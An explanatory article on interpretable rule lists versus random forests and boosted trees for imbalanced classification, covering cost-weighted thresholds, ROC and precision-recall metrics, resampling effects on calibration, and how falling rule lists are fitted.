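# Can interpretable rule lists match boosted trees and random forests on imbalanced classification tasks?

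## Rule lists, tree ensembles and imbalanced classes

A rule list is a classifier made of a short series of if-then rules that a person can read in order and apply by hand. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. The common kinds are random forests and boosted trees. Ensembles predict well on tabular data, but they are too complex for a person to read. Machine learning researchers have long asked how much predictive quality people give up by using a rule list instead. This is harder to answer when the class of interest is rare, because a model can then be right 90% of the time while missing every case in that class.

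Rule lists are desirable because the people they affect can check them. An applicant denied a loan by a six-rule list can find the rule that applied, check its facts, and argue that the rule is a bad one. An applicant denied by an ensemble has a score and perhaps an explanation that other software produced afterwards. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, read the European General Data Protection Regulation as requiring explanations for automated decisions that weigh heavily on individuals. They also warn against after-the-fact explanations, since a model's owner can manipulate them to under-report its unfairness.

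### The parts of a rule list

Rivest (1987) introduced rule lists in *Learning Decision Lists* under the name "decision lists". A rule list is an ordered series of condition-output pairs, and each case takes the output of the first condition it satisfies. The condition in the if-part of a rule is called its antecedent and consists of one or more simple tests joined by "and". The last condition, the "else", is always true, so it covers every case that satisfies no antecedent. Rivest suggested reading such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions early in the list and the general pattern late.

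Rivest's lists output only 0 or 1. Many later lists give each rule a probability, the share of positives (members of the class of interest) among the training cases that the rule caught. If those probabilities never rise from one rule to the next, the list is a falling rule list. Wang and Rudin (2015) proposed this form in *Falling Rule Lists*, with hospitals in mind.

Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, fitted a falling rule list to records of a bank's campaign to sell term deposits, which are savings accounts with a fixed duration. A positive is a client who subscribed. The list below gives each rule's conditions in plain words and the number of clients it caught.

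| Rule | Condition | Probability of subscribing | Subscribed | Did not subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the previous campaign succeeded with the client, and the client has no credit in default | 0.65 | 978 | 531 |
| 2 | Else if the client is 60 to 99 years old, with no credit in default | 0.28 | 434 | 1,113 |
| 3 | Else if the client is 17 to 29 years old, with no housing loan | 0.25 | 504 | 1,539 |
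| 4 | Else if the bank made two or more contacts before this campaign, and the client has no housing loan | 0.23 | 242 | 794 |
| 5 | Else if the bank made one contact in this campaign, and the client has no housing loan | 0.14 | 658 | 4,092 |
| 6 | Else if the bank made two or more contacts before this campaign, and the client has tertiary education | 0.13 | 108 | 707 |
| 7 | Else | 0.07 | 2,365 | 31,146 |

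For example, a client might be 27, with no housing loan and no credit in default, and the bank might have contacted them three times before this campaign without a sale. Rule 1 does not apply because the previous campaign failed, and rule 2 does not apply because of the client's age. The client meets both conditions of rule 3, so the search stops there and the estimate is 0.25, which is 504 out of the 2,043 training clients whom rule 3 caught. The client also meets the condition of rule 4, but rule 3 comes first.

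The order of the rules makes a list quick to use, but it also makes individual rules easy to misread. The 0.23 in rule 4 is the subscription rate among people with two earlier contacts and no housing loan who remain after rules 1 to 3 have removed most of the earlier successes, the over-sixties and the under-thirties. It does not apply to everyone who meets rule 4's conditions, so quoting the rule alone is misleading. The longer the list, the more exclusions a reader has to keep in mind.

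The falling order helps most when the user cares mainly about the cases at the top of the list. Wang and Rudin fitted a falling list to 961 mammography cases. Its first rule covers patients aged 60 or over with an irregularly shaped tumour, whose malignancy risk is 85%. Its final "else" covers the remaining 366 patients, whose risk is 10%. A physician who needs only the most urgent patients can stop after a rule or two. The bank can likewise phone the 1,509 clients covered by rule 1 first.

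### Rule sets and decision trees

A rule set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. It classifies a case as positive if the case satisfies any rule, and as negative otherwise. Each rule holds by itself, so the reader avoids the trouble with rule 4 described above. But such a rule set cannot state an exception first ("not if the client is in default") and then the pattern. Rivest proved that lists are more expressive than rule sets when rules in both have the same maximum number of tests. Any rule set becomes a list if every rule outputs 1 and the final "else" outputs 0, but some lists have no equivalent rule set with rules that short.

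A decision tree passes each case through a series of tests, starting at the root. The result of each test determines the next one, until the case reaches a leaf that holds a class or a probability. Each leaf is equivalent to one if-then rule whose conditions are the test results along the path to it. No case satisfies more than one of these rules, so their order does not matter.

Small trees are about as readable as lists. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) recalls showing a group of Colorado judges a large decision tree that predicted how long criminal cases took from arraignment to sentencing. One of its splits separated off District N, where delays were longer. As the judges left, he overheard one tell another that they had known the people in District N were dragging their feet. In practice, a model is interpretable when its audience can recognise or dispute it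 in this way.

A falling rule list puts the high-risk cases at the top. Chen and Rudin point out that the high-risk leaves of a tree may lie in quite different branches, so finding all of them means checking many conditions even when the tree is shallow. Rivest showed that a list whose rules have at most k tests can represent any tree of depth k, and much else besides. Aïvodji and colleagues infer from this that lists give more compact models, but the theorem limits only the length of each rule, not the number of rules. A tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves, and the list that Rivest's proof would build from it, with one rule for every positive leaf, could be far too long to read. Whether a shorter list would be enough depends on the data.

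### How ensembles predict

A random forest combines many decision trees and assigns each case to the class that gets the most votes from them. In the procedure Breiman described in *Random Forests* (2001), each tree grows to full size without pruning. It is trained on its own sample, drawn at random with replacement from the original data, which leaves out about a third of the cases. At every split, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the input variables and chooses the best split among those. This randomness makes the trees differ. Breiman showed that a forest's error depends on how strong the individual trees are and how closely their errors are correlated, so combining many nearly identical trees would improve little on a single one.

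AdaBoost builds its trees one after another, and each depends on those before it. (The method works with any simple classifier. In this comparison the simple classifiers are trees.) Schapire (2001), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, gives the steps:

1. Give every training case the same weight.
2. Fit a tree to the weighted cases and measure its weighted error, ε.
3. Give the tree a voting weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
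4. Raise the weights of the cases that the tree got wrong, lower the others, and return to step 2.

The prediction is a weighted majority vote of the trees. A tree with an error of 0.2 gets a voting weight of about 0.69 and a tree with an error of 0.4 gets about 0.20, so the better tree counts more than three times as much. After a tree with an error of 0.2, the weight of each misclassified case relative to the correctly classified cases quadruples, so errors on the misclassified cases count more when the next tree is trained.

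Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001) developed for regression trees in *Greedy function approximation*, also adds trees in sequence, but the trees do not vote. Each new tree is fitted to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. Each leaf holds a number, and the prediction for a case is the sum of the numbers in the leaves it falls into, one per tree. For a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. *XGBoost* (2016) describes a widely used implementation that adds a penalty for complicated trees to the quantity that training minimises.

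A single tree in these models might be readable, but the whole ensemble is not. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) count 32,000 if-then rules, one for each leaf, in a boosted ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6. Even one client's prediction is the sum of 500 leaf values, reached through up to 3,000 tests, so no single leaf determines it. In the bank's list, one rule decides each case, and a client can dispute that rule.

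Some authors, including Friedman, call boosted trees interpretable, and there are tools that, for example, rank the variables by importance or plot how the average prediction changes with age. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Random Forests* that such tools describe selected aspects of a model but do not supply a model that a person could use to make the prediction. In the comparison with rule lists, "readable" means that a person could use the model in this way.

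People accept ensembles, though they are hard to read, because they can predict much better than a single tree. When Liu and colleagues predicted household income from survey answers, a tree with four leaves explained 28% of the variance in new data and a 500-tree ensemble explained 55%. Ten weighted rules extracted from that ensemble explained 50%. This is weak evidence about rare classes, because it comes from one data set with a numerical outcome, and a weighted sum of rules is harder to apply by hand than a list. Still, it suggests that the size of an ensemble may be a poor guide to how much accuracy a readable model must lose. The gain from an ensemble also varies widely between problems. When Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, the error on handwritten ZIP code digits fell from 17.1% to 6.2%, but on a diabetes data set it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

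### Class imbalance and the basic scores

Those last figures are error rates, which treat all mistakes alike. They are misleading under class imbalance, where positives are much rarer than negatives. In the bank data, 5,289 of the 45,211 clients subscribed, or 11.7%. A model that always predicts "no" is therefore right for 88.3% of clients, but it is useless to the bank because it finds no subscribers. This imbalance is moderate, with about 7.5 negatives for every positive. With one positive in a thousand, the same model would be 99.9% accurate.

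Six other scores recur in comparisons of rule lists and ensembles:

- The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive.
- Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct.
- Recall is another name for the true positive rate, usual where precision is the other score.
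- The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which some studies compute for each class and then average.
- The G-mean is the geometric mean of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the classifier gets right.

The counts in the bank's list are enough to work these out. To turn the list into a yes-or-no classifier, the bank has to choose a cutoff and phone the clients caught by the rules above it. The table gives the results for four cutoffs. Chen and Rudin fitted the list to these same clients, so the scores would probably be a little lower for new ones.

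| Clients the bank phones | Accuracy | True positive rate (recall) | False positive rate | Precision | F1-score | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 88.3% | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 1 only | 89.3% | 18.5% | 1.3% | 64.8% | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Rules 1 to 4 | 84.3% | 40.8% | 10.0% | 35.2% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Rules 1 to 6 | 75.4% | 55.3% | 22.0% | 25.0% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Phoning only the clients covered by rule 1 gives barely higher accuracy than phoning nobody, and continuing down the list lowers it below that level. The F1-score is highest when the bank stops after rule 4, and the G-mean is highest after rule 6. Every row uses the same list, so a study that reports one score for a rule list and one for a forest may be comparing stopping points as much as models. Accuracy is the wrong guide for the bank because, as Chen and Rudin observe, missing a willing client loses substantial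 revenue, while a wasted call costs next to nothing.

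## Costs, thresholds and scores in a fair comparison

The bank can stop phoning after any rule in its list, and the best place to stop depends on the costs of a wasted call and a missed subscriber. Let these costs be 1 and w, where w is the positive-class weight. If a client subscribes with probability p, phoning them has an expected cost of 1 − p and not phoning them has an expected cost of wp. Phoning has the lower expected cost when 1 − p < wp, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + w).

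If a missed positive and a false alarm have equal costs, the probability threshold for acting on a case is 0.5. If a missed positive costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, so it is worth acting on many cases that will probably turn out negative.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general threshold that also accounts for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Let A be how much worse a false alarm is than a correct "no", and B how much worse a missed positive is than a correct "yes". The threshold is A/(A + B), so w is B/A. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud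 exceeds 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 3.8%. Comparisons of classifiers usually simplify this by using one w for every case.

### The bank's list at different costs

A rule list makes the threshold easy to apply, because everyone caught by a rule gets the same probability and the same decision. The weighted loss is *w* times the number of missed positives plus the number of false alarms, all divided by the number of cases. If a rule catches *a* subscribers (the positives) and *b* others, phoning them all adds *b* to that sum and phoning none of them adds *wa*. Phoning therefore gives the lower loss exactly when the rule's share of subscribers, *a*/(*a* + *b*), exceeds 1/(1 + *w*). Chen and Rudin use this to prove that no other threshold gives a list a lower weighted loss on its training data.

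At w = 1, only rule 1 of the bank's list has a high enough share of subscribers to pass the threshold. At w = 7 the threshold falls to 0.125, and rules 1 to 6 pass. This raises the true positive rate from 18.5% to 55.3% and the false positive rate from 1.3% to 22.0%. The 2,365 missed subscribers cost 16,555 and the wasted calls cost 8,776, for a total of 0.560 per client.

| w | Threshold | Rules whose clients the bank phones | Weighted loss of the list | Weighted loss of phoning nobody |
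|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 1 and 2 | 0.294 | 0.351 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 1 to 4 | 0.434 | 0.585 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 1 to 6 | 0.560 | 0.819 |
| 15 | 0.063 | All, including the "else" | 0.883 | 1.755 |

Phoning everybody has a weighted loss of 0.883 whatever w is. The list is therefore barely better than phoning nobody at w = 1, and much better than phoning everybody or nobody at w = 7. Above w = 13.2 the list is no use, because even the clients in its final "else" are worth a call. Like the earlier scores, these losses come from the training data.

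The same arithmetic shows that researchers who tune a threshold for the F1-score or the G-mean are in effect choosing a cost ratio, even though neither score includes costs, and they usually do so without consulting the bank. The F1-score was highest when the bank stopped after rule 4, which is the best choice for any w between 3.3 and 6.2. The G-mean was highest after rule 6, which is the best choice for w between 6.5 and 13.2.

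Medical researchers often report net benefit instead of weighted loss. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) defines net benefit as the number of true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the number of false positives, all divided by the number of patients, where t is the threshold. A doctor who treats at a risk of 0.1 accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so w = 9. When t = 1/(1 + w), the factor t/(1 − t) equals 1/w, so the model with the higher net benefit always has the lower weighted loss.

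### ROC curves

Often w is unknown or differs between users, so researchers look at all thresholds at once, usually with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each threshold gives one point, which is further right the more false alarms it causes and higher the more positives it finds. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the classifier labels nothing positive, to the top right, where it labels everything positive.

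The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The bank's list has an area of about 0.69 on its training data. Much of the shortfall comes from ties. In 35% of all pairs of one subscriber and one non-subscriber, both clients fall into the final "else" and get the same score. These ties appear on the plot as a long straight line from the last rule's point to the top right corner. A forest of several hundred trees gives many more distinct scores, so it can rank clients whom a short list leaves tied.

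If a false negative counts w times as much as a false positive and π is the share of positives, the weighted loss at a point on a model's ROC curve is wπ(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For a known w, only the point with the lowest loss matters. When one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, that model has the lower loss at every w. When the curves cross, the better model depends on w, and the model with the larger area under its curve may have the higher loss at the user's w.

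### Moving the threshold or retraining

Researchers can draw a curve for a learning method in two ways. They can train one model and move its threshold, which gives a threshold-swept curve. Or they can train a new model for each of several values of w and plot each model's single operating point, which gives a cost-swept curve, the kind that Chen and Rudin drew. The two look alike and authors call both ROC curves, but methods can rank differently on them.

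Rule lists tend to gain from a cost sweep. The bank's list has seven distinct probabilities and so only six operating points between "nobody" and "everybody". A list refitted for w = 15 could use its rules to split the 33,511 clients that the printed list groups together in its final "else". If the fitting algorithm finds the best list of a given length for each w, that list's training loss at that w is never higher than that of a fixed list of the same length.

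Random forests may gain little from class weights. When every tree grows until each leaf holds a single class, a leaf's vote is the same whatever the weight on positives, so the weights can only affect which splits the algorithm chooses. Elkan proved that under one common type of splitting criterion, changing the class balance does not change the chosen splits, and argued that the effect is usually small for other criteria. (Pruning is more sensitive to class balance. When positives are rare, standard pruning can reduce a tree to a single node that always predicts negative.) A forest that takes a majority vote may therefore have much the same operating point at w = 1 and w = 19, while varying the same forest's decision threshold would cover the whole range. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then applying the cost threshold to the estimated probabilities.

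A cost-swept comparison in which the forest always takes a majority vote is likely to favor the list, and a threshold-swept comparison is likely to favor the forest. The appropriate comparison depends on the use. A hospital that has settled on w can have a list built for that value, and the cost sweep shows how that list would perform. But a cost-swept curve for lists describes ten or so different lists, and a doctor who has learned one of them can use only that list's few operating points. The area under a cost-swept curve also lacks its usual meaning, because no single model ranks the cases.

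### ROC against precision-recall

Researchers have long disagreed about whether ROC curves are suitable for rare classes. The alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. For a random ranking, the area under this curve (AUPRC) equals the share of positives, which is 0.01 when one case in a hundred is positive.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, use simulated classifiers to argue for precision-recall curves. In one simulation, a classifier found half of 1,000 positives at a false positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, that gives 160 false alarms and a precision of about 76%. With 10,000 negatives, it gives 1,600 false alarms and a precision of about 24%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, so a reader could easily think the classifier equally useful. They also simulated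 two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, though one put far more positives at the very top of its ranking, and only the area under the precision-recall curve distinguished them.

They then re-tested five programs that look for microRNA genes, on 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had the higher AUPRC, 0.106 against 0.054. The choice of score can therefore decide which method ranks first. Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, found that the same can happen between the F1-score and the G-mean for methods that handle imbalance.

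Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply that the precision-recall curve reflects the data set as well as the classifier. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, they simulated classifiers of fixed skill on data with one, nine and 99 negatives per positive. AUROC stayed the same, but AUPRC changed drastically, and neither subtracting the random baseline nor dividing by it put the AUPRC values on a common scale. This is a problem when averaging AUPRC over many data sets, because a gap of 0.05 can mean quite different things on two of them. For users who care about the top of the ranking, they suggest the area under only the left part of the ROC curve, such as up to a false positive rate of 10%. This measure also separated classifiers like Saito and Rehmsmeier's pair.

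*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how the two metrics differ. Both can be computed from the false positive rates found by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these rates. AUPRC is also 1 minus an average, but each rate is first divided by the share of all cases that score above its threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of negatives. Few cases score above a high threshold, so AUPRC gives much more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking.

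Suppose a ranking of ten cases has its two positives in second and tenth place. AUROC is 0.44, and average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, is 0.35. Moving either positive up one place raises AUROC to 0.50. Average precision rises to 0.60 if the upper positive moves to first place, but only to 0.36 if the lower one moves to ninth.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the decision to use AUPRC should depend on which errors do more harm, not on class imbalance. AUPRC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, which is appropriate when false alarms are worse, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate molecules. When missed positives are worse, as in cancer screening, the threshold will be low, and the errors that matter are positives far down the ranking. The researchers also prove that when one group of people has a much lower rate of positives than another,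 the correction that raises AUPRC most will tend to be in the higher-rate group. They found 424 papers that recommended AUPRC for imbalanced data, and 167 of them gave no source for the claim. Newer guides such as *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still give this advice.

Their argument about costs depends on how w compares with the number of negatives per positive. When the two are equal, the threshold equals the overall share of positives. When w is much smaller, the errors that matter are at the top of the ranking, so Saito and Rehmsmeier's concern about early errors applies even though a missed positive costs more than a false alarm. If one case in a thousand is positive, for example, very few cases will reach even a threshold of 0.1. For the bank, with 7.5 negatives per positive, w = 7 puts the threshold just above the overall share of positives.

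*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ranking cases by the ratio of their likelihood under the positive class to their likelihood under the negative class gives the lowest false positive rate at every recall, and hence the highest AUPRC. The same ranking therefore also has the highest AUROC. If one model's ROC curve is above another's throughout, its precision is also higher at every recall, so AUROC and AUPRC can rank two models differently only when their ROC curves cross. In that case, the weighted loss over the plausible range of w is a better guide than either area.

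### What reweighting and resampling do to probabilities

The threshold 1/(1 + w) is correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p are positive. Many people who work with rare classes change the training data in ways that break calibration. They delete negatives at random (undersampling), duplicate positives (oversampling), or create synthetic positives by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). Others leave the data unchanged and give each positive more weight in training.

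A pure reweighting that counts each positive r times multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by r. Balancing the bank's data would require r = 7.5. The list would then give the clients in rule 2, 28% of whom subscribed, a probability of 75%, and the probability for those in the final "else" would rise from 7% to 36%. This is a particular problem for a rule list because people read its probabilities directly.

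Weighting positive examples by w and using a threshold of 0.5 leads to the same decisions as leaving the data unweighted and using a threshold of 1/(1 + w). This is a special case of a theorem by Elkan, and it assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Weighting the data and also lowering the threshold applies w twice. With w = 7, this is the same as using a threshold of 1/50 on the original probabilities, which treats a missed positive as 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

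van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested resampling on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour near the ovary, 20% of them malignant. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling. Without it, the predicted risks were about right on average. After it, they were too high by 1.3 to 1.5 on the log-odds scale. That is close to 1.44, the logarithm of the number of benign cases per malignant one in the training data, and so about what the formula for reweighting predicts. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on unaltered data found only about 30% of the cancers. Lowering its threshold to the share of malignant tumours brought this to around 70%, much the same as resampling did.

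Newer work extends the finding to tree ensembles, though the damage varies. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models including forests and boosted trees on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. Resampling lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 on average and made the predicted probabilities worse. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the average gap between predicted and actual rates for forests and boosted trees on five data sets. The gap was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On the most imbalanced data set, with 70 negatives per positive, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mostly to the small training sample of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a balanced sample of that size did equally badly. But the control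 sample had the same artificial balance, so it cannot separate the effect of sample size from the effect of balancing.

Recalibration, which fits a correction to the scores on held-out data, reduced the gap for Liu's SMOTE models to 0.021. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not fully repair the damage. The safest course is to leave the data unaltered and move the threshold instead. Even then an ensemble may need recalibrating, since Liu's boosted trees had a gap of 0.082 on unaltered data, against 0.023 for the forests. Applying the threshold 1/(1 + w) to uncorrected boosting scores could make the ensemble lose to a list because of miscalibration that a few lines of code would remove.

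### What a fair comparison needs

Most of the requirements follow from these points.

- **The same inputs.** Many rule-list algorithms need numerical variables cut into ranges first. The ensemble should still get the original numbers, because anyone who used one would supply them. Any preparation of the data must use the training cases only.
- **Tuning on both sides.** The length of the list and the minimum support of its rules matter, and so do the depth, number and learning rate of boosted trees. Liu and Luo gave every method 20 tuning trials on the same splits, which is a reasonable model to follow. An untuned ensemble is a weak opponent.
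- **The costs for both sides.** If the list is fitted for w, the ensemble should get w too, either as a training weight or through its threshold, and not as both.
- **A threshold chosen without the test set.** Choosing the best threshold on the test cases gives every model an optimistic score, and gives most help to the ensemble, which has thousands of thresholds to choose from where a short list has six.
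- **Resampling after the split.** If SMOTE runs on the whole data set first, synthetic training cases can be close copies of test cases. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, estimate from a random sample of 300 applications that 37% make this mistake.
- **Repeated splits.** Liu's most imbalanced data set has 34 positives among 2,417 cases. A test set with a fifth of the data contains about seven, so one more correct answer raises the true positive rate by some 14 percentage points.

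Repeated splits show how much a result depends on how one data set is divided, but not whether it would hold on another data set. Liu ran statistical tests on up to 100 matched results, but these came from five data sets, two kinds of ensemble and ten random seeds. Different seeds reshuffle the same cases, so the 100 results carry much less information than 100 data sets would. One test found a drop of 0.002 in AUROC highly significant, though Liu rightly calls the drop negligible in size.

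The usual way to compare methods across many data sets is the Friedman test. The researcher ranks the methods from best to worst on each data set, then averages each method's ranks across data sets. If all k methods were equally good, every average would be near (k + 1)/2. The test measures how far the averages R are from this value over N data sets, using the statistic 12N/(k(k + 1)) × (ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4). A large value means that the methods probably differ, but it doesn't identify which ones.

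The Nemenyi test then compares the methods in pairs. With k methods and N data sets, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than q√(k(k + 1)/(6N)), where q comes from a table and is 2.73 for five methods at the 5% level. For five methods, the averages must differ by 1.93 ranks with ten data sets and by 1.11 with 30.

Ranks ignore the size of a difference. A list that loses to a forest by 0.001 on every data set gets the same ranks as one that loses by 0.1, though the bank might accept the smaller loss in return for rules it can read. The tests can also miss real differences. With ten data sets and five methods, a list could average a full rank below a forest without the difference being statistically significant, but this is not evidence that the two perform equally well. To support a claim that rule lists match ensembles, a study has to report the size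 of the gap with its uncertainty and specify how large a gap would matter at the costs in question.

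## How a rule list is fitted when one error costs more

A rule list may lose to a forest because rule lists are too limited for the task or because the algorithm chose a poor list. Rudin and Ertekin describe the same problem for decision trees in *Learning Customized and Optimized Lists of Rules with Mathematical Programming*, noting that when a fitted tree performs badly, nobody can tell whether a much better tree exists. When one class is rare, a third possibility is that the algorithm found an excellent list for plain accuracy, but the user cares about weighted loss.

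### Greedy rule learning

Most rule learners are greedy, meaning they take the step that looks best at the time and seldom revisit it. RIPPER, which Cohen introduced in 1995, is a common example. It grows a rule one condition at a time, prunes it, removes the cases the rule catches, and starts on the next rule. At the end it revises the rules one by one. RIPPER is fast even on large data sets, but it fits each rule only to the cases left by earlier rules, so a poor early choice affects all the later rules.

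RIPPER has no setting for weighting one kind of error more than the other. The scores that guide its growing and pruning count positive and negative cases equally. In the bank's list, rule 5 catches 658 subscribers and 4,092 other clients. If all errors count equally, phoning these clients is much worse than not phoning them. At w = 7 phoning is better, because missing the 658 subscribers would count as 4,606 errors. When Chen and Rudin varied w, RIPPER's result stayed the same, so its curve was a single point.

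A user can work around this by copying each positive w times before training. But RIPPER prunes its rules on held-out cases, so copies of one client can end up in both the data used to build a rule and the data used to prune it, making the rule look better than it is.

### An objective with costs in it

Chen and Rudin instead defined a score for falling rule lists and searched for the list with the best score. They first collected candidate antecedents, using a standard algorithm for finding combinations of conditions that occur often. Each candidate had at most two tests and had to cover at least 10% of the subscribers or at least 10% of the other clients. This produced 276 candidates from 12 variables.

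Measuring support within each class matters when positives are rare. Rule 1 of the bank's list covers 18.5% of subscribers but only 3.3% of all clients, so a 10% minimum over the whole data set would have excluded the list's best rule. The within-class minimum still excludes any pattern that covers fewer than 529 subscribers and fewer than 3,993 others, a restriction that a forest trained on the same data does not have.

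Fitting a rule list means minimising the weighted loss, at the usual threshold of 1/(1 + w), plus a penalty C for every rule except the "else". The list must be falling, down to and including the "else", and every antecedent must come from the candidates.

C sets how much a rule must reduce the loss to be kept. Chen and Rudin mostly used C = 0.000001. With 45,211 clients, one wasted call adds 0.000022 to the loss, so a rule that prevents a single wasted call is worth keeping, and the penalty does little more than break ties. At C = 0.01, a rule has to prevent the equivalent of 452 wasted calls, and the list they obtained for w = 7 shrank from six rules to four. At C = 0.1, the only rule left was to phone clients who have no housing loan and whom the bank contacts by mobile phone.

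### Building lists at random

With 276 candidates there are about 400 trillion ordered lists of six rules. Chen and Rudin sample from them with a Monte Carlo search, which builds many lists partly at random and keeps the best. One round goes like this:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Stop if a calculation shows that no further rule can help. Otherwise, stop anyway with some probability.
3. For every unused antecedent, work out the share of positives among the cases that it would catch at this point in the list. Discard the antecedent if it fails any of the tests described below.
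4. Pick one of the surviving antecedents at random, add it as the next rule, and return to step 2. If none survive, stop.
5. After stopping, add the "else", compute the objective, and keep the list if it beats the best one so far.

The search keeps the best list found so far from one round to the next and uses it to make one of the tests stricter over time. In the bank experiment, the search soon had fewer than 60 of the 276 antecedents to consider at any step.

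### Three facts that shorten the search

In an optimal falling rule list, every rule has a share of positives above 1/(1 + w). If a rule's share is at or below that threshold, the later rules and the "else" have shares no higher, so the classifier labels all cases from that rule onward negative. Cutting the list off just before that rule leaves every decision unchanged and lowers the objective by C for each rule removed.

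The bank's list narrowly passes this check. Its last rule covers 815 clients, of whom 108 subscribed, a share of 0.1325 against a threshold of 0.125 at w = 7. Phoning these clients wastes 707 calls, while not phoning them would miss 108 subscribers, equivalent to 756 wasted calls. The rule therefore saves the equivalent of 49 wasted calls in a campaign of 45,211 clients.

Every rule in an optimal list lies above the threshold, so every rule leads to the same decision. Such a list therefore cannot express exceptions, as other rule lists can. The bank's list at w = 7, for example, amounts to the rule set "phone anyone who meets at least one of these six conditions", although the order of the rules still ranks the clients.

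**A list can be completed only if the remaining cases have a low enough share of positives.** A prefix is the set of rules chosen so far, in order, without an "else". Chen and Rudin prove that a prefix can become a falling list exactly when the share of positives among the cases it has not caught is no higher than the share in its last rule. In that case, adding the "else" immediately gives a valid list. Otherwise, however later rules divide the remaining cases, at least one group will have a higher share than the last rule, which breaks the falling order.

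For example, suppose the second rule covered everyone with a housing loan. Only 6.8% of those clients subscribed, compared with 13.8% of the clients then remaining, so no falling list can begin this way. At w = 7, the threshold excludes this rule. At w = 19, the threshold is 0.05, which is below 6.8%, so only the feasibility test excludes it.

**Every prefix has a lower bound on the loss of any list that begins with it.** Let a be the share of positives in the prefix's last rule, and let P and N be the numbers of positives and negatives not yet caught, out of n training cases. The bound is the cost of the prefix so far plus the smallest of three amounts:

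- wP/n, the cost of stopping here and labelling the rest negative;
- N/n, the cost of stopping here and labelling the rest positive;
- (1/a − 1)P/n + C, the cost of one ideal further rule.

The ideal rule catches every remaining positive along with as few negatives as the falling constraint allows. Its share of positives cannot exceed a, so it must catch at least 1/a − 1 negatives for each positive. A real antecedent may do worse than this ideal rule but cannot do better. If the bound is no lower than the best objective found so far, the search drops the prefix and every list that starts with it.

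For the bank, the six-rule list has a weighted loss of 0.560 at w = 7. Once the search has found it, the bound excludes any list whose first rule has a share below about 17%, because no later rule can have a higher share. The bound is much weaker after a strong first rule. It is 0.064 after rule 1 alone, 0.315 after rule 4 and 0.519 after rule 5. This fits with Chen and Rudin's plots, in which the number of candidates generally drops sharply once a list has three or four rules.

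### What the search finds

Chen and Rudin print the lists the search returned for four values of w. The table compares each one with the list for w = 7, which the bank can also use for other costs by moving its threshold. All losses are measured on training data.

| w | Threshold | Rules in the refitted list | Share of subscribers in its last rule | Loss of the refitted list | Loss of the w = 7 list at this threshold |
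|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 3 | 0.563 | 0.1070 | 0.1071 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 5 | 0.298 | 0.2922 | 0.2936 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 4 | 0.233 | 0.4333 | 0.4342 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 6 | 0.133 | 0.5603 | 0.5603 |

Rule lists can benefit from a cost sweep, but on these data refitting gains almost nothing between w = 1 and w = 7 (at most 0.0014). The gain should be larger above w = 13.2, where the printed list has no useful threshold left.

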